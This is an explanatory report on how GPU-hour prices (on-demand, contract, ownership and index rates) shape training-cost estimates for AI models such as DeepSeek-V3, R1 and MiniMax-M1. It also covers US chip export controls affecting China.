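# Rental and Ownership Prices of AI Chips and What They Do to Training-Cost Estimates

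## How chip-hours are turned into a training cost

Training a modern AI model means running hundreds or thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. These processors are called accelerators, chips or GPUs (graphics processing units), and the American company Nvidia makes most of them. Using one chip for one hour counts as one GPU-hour. Companies, investors and governments use training costs to judge who can afford to build such models and how fast the expense is rising. Developers rarely disclose their costs, so most of the available figures are estimates.

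The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. It multiplied the 2.788 million GPU-hours it reported using by an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. How reliable is such an estimate, and what evidence is there for a more accurate price?

The calculation itself is one line:

cost = GPU-hours × hourly rate

Because the cost is proportional to the rate, any percentage error in the rate becomes the same percentage error in the cost. If a developer reports one million GPU-hours and an analyst prices them at $3 each when the true rate was $2, the estimate is $3 million instead of $2 million, which is 50% too high. A more accurate count of hours would not correct this error. Errors in the two factors also multiply, so hours that are 10% too low and a rate that is 30% too low give a cost that is 37% too low.

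### Where the hours come from

Some developers publish their GPU-hours but not their costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million on the newer H200 for the Swiss model Apertus, but leaves the cost column blank for both. To estimate the cost, readers have to multiply the hours by an hourly rate per chip. Other developers give the number of chips and the duration, from which readers can calculate the GPU-hours. The Chinese company MiniMax ran one stage of training on 512 chips for three weeks, or 512 × 21 days × 24 hours = 258,048 GPU-hours.

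Where a developer publishes neither, analysts work from the amount of arithmetic that the training required:

GPU-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The usual rule of thumb for the total number of operations is six per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Two of the six compute the model's prediction, and the other four correct the parameters afterwards.

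DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient test of the formula because its actual GPU-hours are public. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Its peak speed is about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At a guessed utilisation of 40%, the formula gives 2.3 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million for this main stage of training, so the estimate is about 13% low, and the true utilisation by this measure was nearer 35%.

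That is a good result, but it depends on the guessed utilisation. The estimate would have been 1.8 million hours at 50% utilisation and 3.1 million at 30%. It also depends on the choice of peak speed. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, and an analyst who combined the 8-bit peak with 40% utilisation would have got less than half the real number of hours.

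Even so, the hours are often more certain than the hourly price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) does a similar check on V3 with its own formula for the operations, and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. DeepSeek's figures were 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million. The hours differ by about a tenth, but the costs differ by nearly half because the paper's rate works out to about $1.16 an hour, compared with DeepSeek's $2.

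A chip can sit idle while somebody is still paying for it. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a November paper on AI agents doing biological research, prices the 2,020 GPU-hours in which its chips were working at an assumed $2.00 each, for a total of $4,040. But the project held a machine with eight GPUs for the whole month, and a log from the last part of the campaign shows an average of three of them active. If that average held throughout, the machine was reserved for about 5,700 GPU-hours, and a customer renting all of it at the same rate would have owed about $11,400. Large training runs keep their chips much busier than this, but they still reserve more hours than they use, so the rate in a cost estimate has to match the type of hours counted, whether used or reserved.

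### Which hourly rate

Four kinds of rate turn up in training-cost estimates.

The on-demand price is the rent for a chip taken without commitment, usually a published list price. The contract price is the rent that a customer and a cloud company agree for a fixed term, often one to five years, and usually keep private. The spot price is the current short-term rent, but publishers of price indices define it differently, and some cloud companies use the term for discounted spare capacity that they can take back at short notice, so a spot price is hard to interpret without its definition. For a company that bought its chips, the ownership cost per hour is the loss in value of the chip and its share of the server and network, plus power and other running costs, for each hour of use.

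Which price to use depends on what the estimate is for. Estimating what an outsider would pay to repeat a training run requires a market rental price. For a small job of a few days, the on-demand price is adequate. For a run on 2,048 chips over two months, the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a cloud company would expect a commitment, so a contract price for that quantity and term is closer to what the outsider would pay.

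A developer's actual spending depends on its contract price if it rented the chips, whatever the list price was at the time, and on its ownership cost if it owned them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of the largest models using both cloud rental prices and ownership costs, and found that the rental-based figures were about twice as large on average. They expected cloud prices to overstate the cost, because frontier developers usually own their hardware or have private rental agreements.

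Their ownership calculation rests on how fast chips lose value as better ones appear. They assume a fall of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after one year. The loss to charge to a training run is then approximately

value per chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. Take a chip worth $30,000 at the start of training, including its share of server and network (a round number for illustration). It loses about $1.10 an hour, before electricity. The formula charges the run only for the hours it used, as if somebody else would pay for the rest of the year. A company whose chips stand idle 30% of the time has to recover the loss from the other 70%, and its cost per working hour rises to about $1.58.

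This is an amortised cost, the part of the hardware's purchase price that is assigned to one training run. It can be much smaller than the full purchase price. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware and energy cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million and the cost of acquiring the hardware at $800 million. The amortised cost better reflects what the model used up, but the capital a newcomer would need is closer to the acquisition cost.

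Finally, the cost of training can be measured as opportunity cost, which is the rent a developer gives up by using its own chips instead of renting them to another customer. It equals the market rent at the time of training for as long as the chips were busy. Market rent can be well above the cost of ownership in a shortage and below it in a glut. A company that bought chips cheaply and trained a model during a shortage therefore gave up a lot of rent, even though it spent little. A dispute over whether the model was cheap may arise because the two sides are counting different costs.

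### One run or the whole project

A training-cost estimate depends on which costs it includes, as well as on the hourly rate and the number of chip-hours. Most published estimates cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They leave out the cost of earlier experiments, failed runs and staff, as DeepSeek's own figure does.

Cottier and colleagues tried to estimate what the rest of development adds to the cost of the final run. For computing, they multiplied the cost of the final run by a factor with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4, so a final run costing $10 million implies $12 million to $40 million of computing over the whole development. The evidence for this factor is thin. It comes from what is known about three language models from 2020 to 2022 (GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM) and about computing at Meta. A developer that experiments more on small models, or reuses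 work from an earlier release, could fall outside the range.

Staff are the other large cost besides computing hardware. In four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, research and development staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total amortised cost, counting company shares as pay. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%.

An error in the hourly rate has a smaller proportional effect on the full development cost than on the cost of the final run, because salaries do not change with the price of chips. If hardware is about half to two thirds of the full development cost, a 50% error in hardware cost changes the total by roughly a quarter to a third. The same error changes the cost of the final run by the full 50%. Comparing one company's final run with another's full development budget can easily produce a larger gap than any disagreement over hourly rates.

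### The chips, and when China could buy them

Rates depend on the chip and its location, and American law has determined which chips Chinese developers could buy openly. The chips below appear in nearly all the price evidence. "Hopper" and "Blackwell" are Nvidia's names for two successive generations of chips.

| Chip | What it is | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's main training chip before Hopper | US licence required since 2022 |
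| A800 | A100 with slower links between chips, for China | Until 23 October 2023 |
| H100 | First Hopper chip | US licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | H100 with slower links between chips, for China | 2023, until 23 October |
| H20 | Hopper chip with much lower computing speed, for China | From 2024 to 9 April 2025; afterwards under licence |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | Under case-by-case licence since 15 January 2026; shipments halted by November 2026 |
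| B200, B300 | Blackwell chips | No practical route: US policy is to refuse licences |
| Ascend 910B | AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei | Domestic product, outside the US licensing of exports to China |

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls, set 21 October 2022 as the start date for the advanced-chip part of its first broad rule on China. The rule covered the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same computing speed as the originals but slower links between chips, which kept them outside the limits.

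A second rule closed that gap a year later. Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the affected products in a filing of 17 October 2023, and expected the rule to apply thirty days after publication. According to Fortune (2023), the company was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the controls already applied to its data-centre chips. Accounts in which H800 sales continue until 17 November therefore put the end of sales more than three weeks too late. The rule stopped exports but did not remove chips already in China, where reselling them is legal.

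Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, lasted longer. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that H20 exports needed a licence, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed with its quarterly results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group's study of chip smuggling, says the United States lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025 and China then restricted imports. "Lifted" is a little strong, because the sales that followed still went through licences. A summary of Nvidia's November 2025 quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025) puts H20 revenue under those licences at about $50 million. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement was imposed.

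The H200 followed a similar course. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy on 15 January 2026. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse an application. They now judge each one on its merits if the chip falls below limits on memory bandwidth and "total processing performance", which is roughly peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The performance limit is 21,000. An H200 scores about 15,800, and Blackwell chips score far above the limit. The rule also covers weaker chips, but shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers,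 so a chip sold only in China cannot qualify. Officials still presume that they will refuse applications for anything above the limits. The B200s and B300s in China were smuggled in, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

H200 shipments to China needed Chinese as well as American permission. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in July as negligible even as more Chinese buyers obtained US licences. In its quarterly report the following month, Nvidia (2026) attributed this to restrictions by the Chinese government and said it had made only a fraction of the shipments its licences allowed. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in late August that China had let in a first limited batch for ByteDance and Tencent,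 but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but by November had stopped shipping them again and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The revenue seems too low for a stockpile that size, since $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales or the count is too high.

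Chinese companies could generally get around these restrictions legally by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, at whatever price they could negotiate. A further American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, limits this option. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

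## What developers publish: measured hours and an assumed rate

DeepSeek and MiniMax published the best-known cost figures for Chinese models in the papers that accompanied those models, and the figures are all for the H800. DeepSeek based its figures on an assumed rate of $2 an hour, while MiniMax gave a "rental cost" for a whole training run. Ant Group published hourly costs in yuan, and its figure for a chip of the same class is nearly twice DeepSeek's assumed rate.

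### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of general text. Context extension teaches it to handle longer inputs, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
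| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The sums are correct. DeepSeek introduced the price with the word "assuming" and attached no source to it.

DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. Multiplying 180,000 by the 14.8 trillion tokens gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours, exactly the total it reported. This suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from its training speed instead of adding up a log of chip use. If so, the total leaves out any time the chips spent idle or restarting after faults. That time was probably small, because the run would have taken 54 days at the reported speed and DeepSeek wrote that the stage took less than two months. If it meant calendar time, interruptions added no more than about 12%.

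Some commentators have doubted DeepSeek's reported hours for V3 altogether. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions these doubts and compares the hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 11 times as many for a model of comparable or lower performance. Most of the gap follows from the design of the two models. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses, and both trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* supports this explanation, since its estimate was within about 10% of DeepSeek's hours. That paper concludes that V3 does not escape the scaling laws that relate a model's size and training text to its computing needs. The reported hours are what a model of this design should need, but they still depend partly on DeepSeek's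 own account, because an outsider cannot confirm the number of training tokens from the finished model.

DeepSeek also stated that the $5.576 million covers only the "official training" of V3 and excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested its architecture, algorithms and data. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training are probably too few to include training the R1-series model whose output DeepSeek used to help teach V3 to reason.

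### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it by training the pre-trained version of V3 with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) originally gave no computing figures. DeepSeek added them later that year in the supplement to the version published in *Nature*.

| Stage | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
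|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a trial model | 512 chips, about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips, about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero belongs in the total because DeepSeek used its answers to make some of R1's training examples. Multiplying chips by time gives 101,376 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 40,960 for R1, which matches the table. The text says R1's training took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", which is slightly inconsistent because four full days are 96 hours. Using 96 hours would add about 8,000 GPU-hours and $16,000.

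The $294,000 is the cost of turning an existing model, V3, into a reasoning model. Starting from scratch would also require training V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million at the same rate. The table does not include DeepSeek's tests of its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used A100 chips.

### MiniMax-M1

MiniMax used 512 H800s for the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) puts the rental cost at $534,700. If the run lasted exactly three weeks, it used 258,048 GPU-hours, at a rate of $2.07 per GPU-hour.

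MiniMax may still have used the same rate as DeepSeek, because "three weeks" is a rounded duration. At exactly $2.00 per GPU-hour, the same sum buys 267,350 GPU-hours, enough to run 512 chips for 21 days and 18 hours, which still rounds to three weeks.

MiniMax is more likely than DeepSeek to have paid something like this price. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, MiniMax's stock-market prospectus states that it has no training clusters of its own, so it must have rented its chips. But the wording of its paper is ambiguous. The summary calls the $534,700 "a rental cost", while the introduction describes the run as "equivalent to" a rental cost of about $0.53 million, which sounds more like a conversion than an amount MiniMax paid.

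The figure also covers only a small part of the work. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax continued training one of its earlier models on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model activates 45.9 billion parameters per token, so the six-operations rule gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. On H800s at the 35% utilisation calculated for V3, that would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million at $2 an hour. MiniMax published no cost for this stage, which was probably about six times as expensive as the reinforcement learning, even before counting the earlier model.

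### Ant Group's hourly costs in yuan

Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company that runs Alipay, set out to show that a developer could train a large model without the best Nvidia chips. It trained Ling-Plus, which has 290 billion parameters and activates 28.8 billion per token, on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of hardware. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the paper on the Ling models, lists a "fair cost per hour" for each kind, identified only by a letter. The dollar amounts below assume 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The last column shows each chip's hourly cost divided by its peak speed, scaled so that device D equals 1.

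| Device | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Cost per hour | Relative cost of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7 yuan ($0.97) | 0.68 |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.5 yuan ($0.63) | 1.35 |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10 yuan ($1.39) | 1.15 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.5 yuan ($3.82) | 1.00 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 yuan ($0.78) | 1.38 |

Readers can identify some of the chips from their specifications. Device D matches the H100 and H800, device C matches the A100 and A800, and device E is very close to the H20.

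Ant estimated that training Ling-Plus on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan (about $880,000) on device D and 5.08 million yuan (about $710,000) on weaker hardware, a saving of 20%. Only device A costs less than device D per unit of peak speed (32% less). The weaker hardware was therefore probably mostly device A, with less efficient training offsetting part of its price advantage. If it wasn't, the other chips must have run much nearer their peak speed than device D did.

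Ant probably used a rate of 27.5 yuan an hour for the H800. At that rate, the cost of 6.35 million yuan per trillion tokens implies 231,000 GPU-hours and a utilisation of 21%, which is well below V3's 35% but believable. At $2 (14.4 yuan) an hour, the same cost would imply 441,000 GPU-hours and a utilisation of only 11%, which would be very poor for pre-training.

It is less clear whether "fair" meant a market rent, an internal charge between departments or a calculated ownership cost. Ant also had a reason to put a high price on the best chips, since it was arguing that developers could save money by doing without them. But it published the figure in March 2025, only three months after DeepSeek's paper. At that rate, V3 would have cost about $10.6 million.

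### Did anybody in China pay $2?

DeepSeek almost certainly did not pay the assumed $2 an hour in rent, because its paper refers to "our cluster" of 2,048 H800s. Its total is therefore an estimate of what an outsider would have paid to rent the same chips, and the estimate's accuracy depends on whether $2 was the market price.

DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour seems to have been a convention. It is a round number in dollars, although a Chinese company renting chips in China would normally pay in yuan, as in Ant's table. The same rate also appears for other chips and in other countries. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 1.376 million H100 hours and a cost of about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which works out at $2 an hour. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, the biology paper that also assumed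 $2.00, does give a reason for the rate, which is that the median on-demand price of its GPU in 2026 was close to that.

The conventional rate could still be close to what companies actually pay. MiniMax's figure is consistent with a real rent of about $2, but rents from price lists and contracts within China are a better test than a number repeated from paper to paper. Ant's figure is the only one of these that a Chinese company gave in yuan for a named purpose, and it is 91% higher.

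Scarcity is one possible reason for the difference. When DeepSeek published its paper, Nvidia had been unable to sell new H800s to China for more than a year. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. A developer that cannot buy more chips may value an hour on the ones it has at far more than the rental price in a well-supplied market.

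The papers are therefore good evidence of how much computing these runs needed, which other researchers can check, but weak evidence of the price. A reader estimating the cost of V3 can use DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours but needs an hourly rate from another source.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's real cost

The $5.576 million figure received little attention outside the field until late January 2025, when R1 made DeepSeek famous. News reports then often presented "$6 million" as the price of matching the leading American companies.

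SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published the most detailed objection on 31 January. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the figure "wrong" and compared it to treating one part of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They also estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate.

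They also gave reasons why the cost of a single training run is a poor guide to the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek first had to invent its methods. One of these, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while answering, and took a team several months of work and computing time. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet but raised billions from investors, because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff.

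But the $1.6 billion covers an entire fleet of chips, and V3 used only a small part of it. The run occupied 2,048 chips for about two months. Its 2.788 million GPU-hours are about 0.6% of the hours that 50,000 chips provide in a year. Patel and colleagues themselves say that DeepSeek shares the fleet with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and that the two use it for trading, research, training and answering users' questions. They also say that all large AI developers own many more chips than they use in any one run. Attributing the fleet's entire cost to V3 would be as misleading as treating the $5.6 million as DeepSeek's whole budget.

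The two figures are compatible even when converted to hourly rates. Suppose the servers last four years and are then worthless, and the $944 million covers their operation for all four years. The fleet would then cost $2.54 billion for 1.75 billion GPU-hours, or about $1.45 an hour if the chips ran constantly and about $2.07 per working hour if they were busy 70% of the time. This is a rough average over chips of very different value, and the H800s must have cost more per hour than the H20s that probably make up much of the rest. But it shows that someone can accept SemiAnalysis's estimate of the fleet and still find $2 an hour reasonable for V3.

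A rental price normally includes the cost of owning the hardware, because a cloud company has to recover what it paid for chips, buildings and power from its customers. Patel and colleagues were therefore partly mistaken when they listed the total cost of ownership among the things that the $6 million excludes. The figure includes that cost, though the assumed rent may put it too low or too high.

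SemiAnalysis's numbers are estimates too. It introduced the 50,000 chips with "we believe", and said it was "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. It also suspected that DeepSeek had kept R1's computing out of the original paper because the amount would reveal a larger fleet than the company wanted people to know about. The figures DeepSeek published later do not support this, since they show 512 chips running for less than two weeks in total, about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. But they leave out the earlier experiments, where a larger fleet would have been useful.

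The disagreement is mostly about what to count. DeepSeek stated that its total excluded research and experiments, but many people who repeated the number left that out. DeepSeek's spending on everything else remains unknown.

### Newer disclosures

DeepSeek has since disclosed less about its GPU-hours. V3's introduction contained the table of GPU-hours and costs. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of two new models and the amount of text they trained on, but no GPU-hours or cost, and the paper's table of contents has no heading for training cost.

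An outsider can still estimate the amount of computation. The larger model, V4-Pro, activates 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. On H800s at V3's utilisation, that would take about 7.8 million GPU-hours. But it is uncertain which chips DeepSeek used. ChinaTalk judged that V4 "probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs", but cited a Chinese news report that linked the model's delay to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips. Anyone estimating V4's training cost therefore has to assume the hours as well as the rate, and an H800 price may not apply.

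When MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, their filings had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development, the kind of figure that the technical papers lack. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these totals with the estimated cost of the models that each company released.

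MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. The $534,700 run for M1 was less than 0.4% of MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of all released models made up 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. An earlier estimate of OpenAI's share in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

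These shares imply that a company's research computing costs about 4 to 10 times as much as its final runs. Cottier and colleagues used a range of 1.2 to 4 for individual models, so the company figures are at or above the top of that range, but they also include basic research and unreleased models. If DeepSeek's spending followed the pattern of the two Chinese companies, the $5.6 million for V3 would imply roughly $25 million to $45 million of research computing. This estimate is rough because three companies are a small sample and their shares differ by more than a factor of two.

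The spending totals come from the companies' accounts, but the cost of the final runs depends on an assumed hourly rate. Denain and Wu calculated H800 hours from the amount of computation, assuming that utilisation was probably 15% to 35% for pre-training, and priced them at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. To estimate the resulting uncertainty in the cost, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn mostly from those ranges.

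Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from its video model Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding all the Hailuo models reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. The figure for Z.ai has a different weakness, because the company owns some equipment but its disclosed spending covers only the computing services it bought from others for research.

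Ant's $3.82 is above the range of prices that Denain and Wu considered likely. The middle of their range is about $2.12, so using Ant's rate would raise the estimated cost of every final run by about 80%. Final runs would then account for roughly 41% of research computing at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai, still less than half at either company.

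## Rental prices outside China: price lists, surveys and indices

The H100 is the best chip for testing DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, because it has the same computing speed as the H800 and dozens of cloud companies outside China rent it out. But its price depends heavily on the seller and the terms. In October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost about $1.68 from the cheapest host on one marketplace and $12.29 in Microsoft's eight-GPU machines.

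An analyst can take a single rental price from a company's price list, the median of many lists, a survey of private contracts, or an index, which is an average that a publisher recalculates regularly under fixed rules. Each source covers a different part of the market.

### Price lists

Price lists are the easiest evidence to check. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated), a guide by the technology company IntuitionLabs, gives these prices, taken from the sellers' own pages on 10 October 2026.

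| Seller and product | Price per H100-hour |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, eight-GPU machine | $12.29 |
| Google Cloud, eight-GPU machine | $11.06 |
| Oracle | $10.00 |
| Microsoft Azure, single GPU | $6.98 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), no commitment | $6.88 |
| CoreWeave | $6.16 |
| AWS, prepaid block of time | $5.97 |
| Nebius | $4.50 |
| Lambda, eight-GPU machine | $3.99 |
| Runpod, "Secure Cloud" | $3.99 |
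| Runpod, "Community Cloud" | $2.69 |

Hyperscalers change their list prices so rarely that the lists are a poor guide to the market. Microsoft has charged $12.29 since December 2023. AWS cut its H100 price by 44% in June 2025, from about $12.29, judging by its current price. An estimate that used the AWS list would have fallen by almost half that month, though the overall market moved much less.

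SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains why a cloud company's on-demand price stays flat for long periods and occasionally jumps. The company usually fixes a price and watches how many of its chips customers are using. It lowers the price if too many sit idle and raises it if all of them are busy. In a shortage, the chips therefore sell out before the price goes up.

### Medians of advertised prices

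Combining many price lists reduces the influence of any one company. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), written for the research firm AIMultiple, tracks 17 chip models at 75 providers. For each chip, Sarı takes the median of each provider's weekly prices over a month, then the median across providers. The index's on-demand price for the H100 was $3.92 in early November 2026.

This median counts every provider once, however many chips it rents out. This keeps Google's $11.06 from distorting the result, but it also means the median is not the price of a typical rented hour. The median also mixes versions of the H100. The SXM version, which most training servers use, has faster links to neighbouring chips than the PCIe version. It also costs more, by $1.10 an hour on Runpod's Secure Cloud.

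Some advertised prices are for chips that nobody can rent. In Sarı's data for 5 November, only 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings had confirmed availability. Many of the other listings had an unknown status, so the true shares available could be higher.

Changes in the list of providers can also move a median. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing, reported that the same index stood at $3.38 for the H100 in August, when it covered 69 providers. The 16% increase by November probably came mostly from higher prices rather than changes in the list, because several companies raised their prices during those months. Runpod's Secure Cloud price rose from $3.29 to $3.99, and Nebius's from $3.85 to $4.50.

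### Surveys of contract prices

SemiAnalysis reports that most GPU rental takes place under privately negotiated contracts of at least six months, so advertised prices miss most of the market. To track the negotiated prices, it surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers every month and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transactions, including a few that it arranged itself.

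Its best-known figure, the price of a one-year H100 contract, was $2.35 an hour in March 2026, the midpoint of a range from $2.00 to $2.70. Two companies signing one-year contracts that month could therefore pay prices 35% apart, both within the normal range. The prices assume that the customer pays about a quarter of the total in advance.

Cloud companies that answer the survey may overstate prices, because they benefit if customers believe that prices are rising. SemiAnalysis also does business in the market it measures, helping AI developers find chips to rent and selling the more detailed data. Even so, its one-year price is the best public match for a training run of DeepSeek-V3's size.

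It is a weaker guide to what the largest developers pay. They often sign for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at once, which SemiAnalysis equates to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They also help design the cluster and run much of the software themselves, so the service they buy differs from what a company gets when it rents a few machines for a year.

### How the indices work

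Financial firms want a rental price that updates every day, and several companies now publish one. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, using 3.5 million price points from rental platforms. Its competitor Ornn uses only completed transactions, according to an announcement on the financial news site Mondo Visione. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that combines advertised prices with the company's contract survey. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft from July, contains the most detailed public rules.

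| Index | Prices sampled | Weighting | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Listings from neoclouds, brokers and marketplaces | Adjusts for configuration and filters outliers | Hyperscalers, which have a separate index |
| Ornn | Completed rentals | By region | Offers that nobody has accepted |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, plus the contract survey for the H100 | Hyperscalers count more than others | Lists that hardly ever change |
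| CF Benchmarks draft | On-demand quotes from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces | Equal for each quote, up to 25% per provider | Hyperscalers, spot and reserved prices |

The regional weighting of Ornn's index comes from Innermost Loop, a newsletter whose author helped found the company. Shanghai Metals Market publishes separate quotes for China in yuan, such as the one in *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*.

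In the CF Benchmarks draft, the index depends heavily on the rules for excluding and weighting quotes. Every hour, the calculation converts each quote to a price for one H100 SXM and removes duplicates. It excludes a provider if its average price has moved by more than 33% since the last accepted figure or differs from the median provider's by more than 60%. The index is the average of the remaining quotes, except that no provider is supposed to carry more than 25% of the weight.

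Suppose one marketplace publishes 60 quotes averaging $2, and the other companies publish 40 averaging $4. A plain average of all the quotes is $2.80. Capping the marketplace at 25% of the weight raises the index to $3.50, even though no price has changed.

The cap can also fail, because the draft applies it only once. The weight taken from the marketplace goes to the other 40 quotes, so each of them counts as 1.875 quotes. A company with 20 of those quotes would make up 37.5% of the index, well over the limit.

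### Why one chip has so many prices

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures of H100 rental prices from almost the same time. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026. The median of 36 advertised on-demand prices from 34 providers was $3.53, 29% higher. The article does not name the publisher of either measure and cautions against comparing them directly.

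Part of the gap probably exists because the transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, and large customers tend to get lower prices. The advertised figure also includes offers that customers may have rejected as too expensive.

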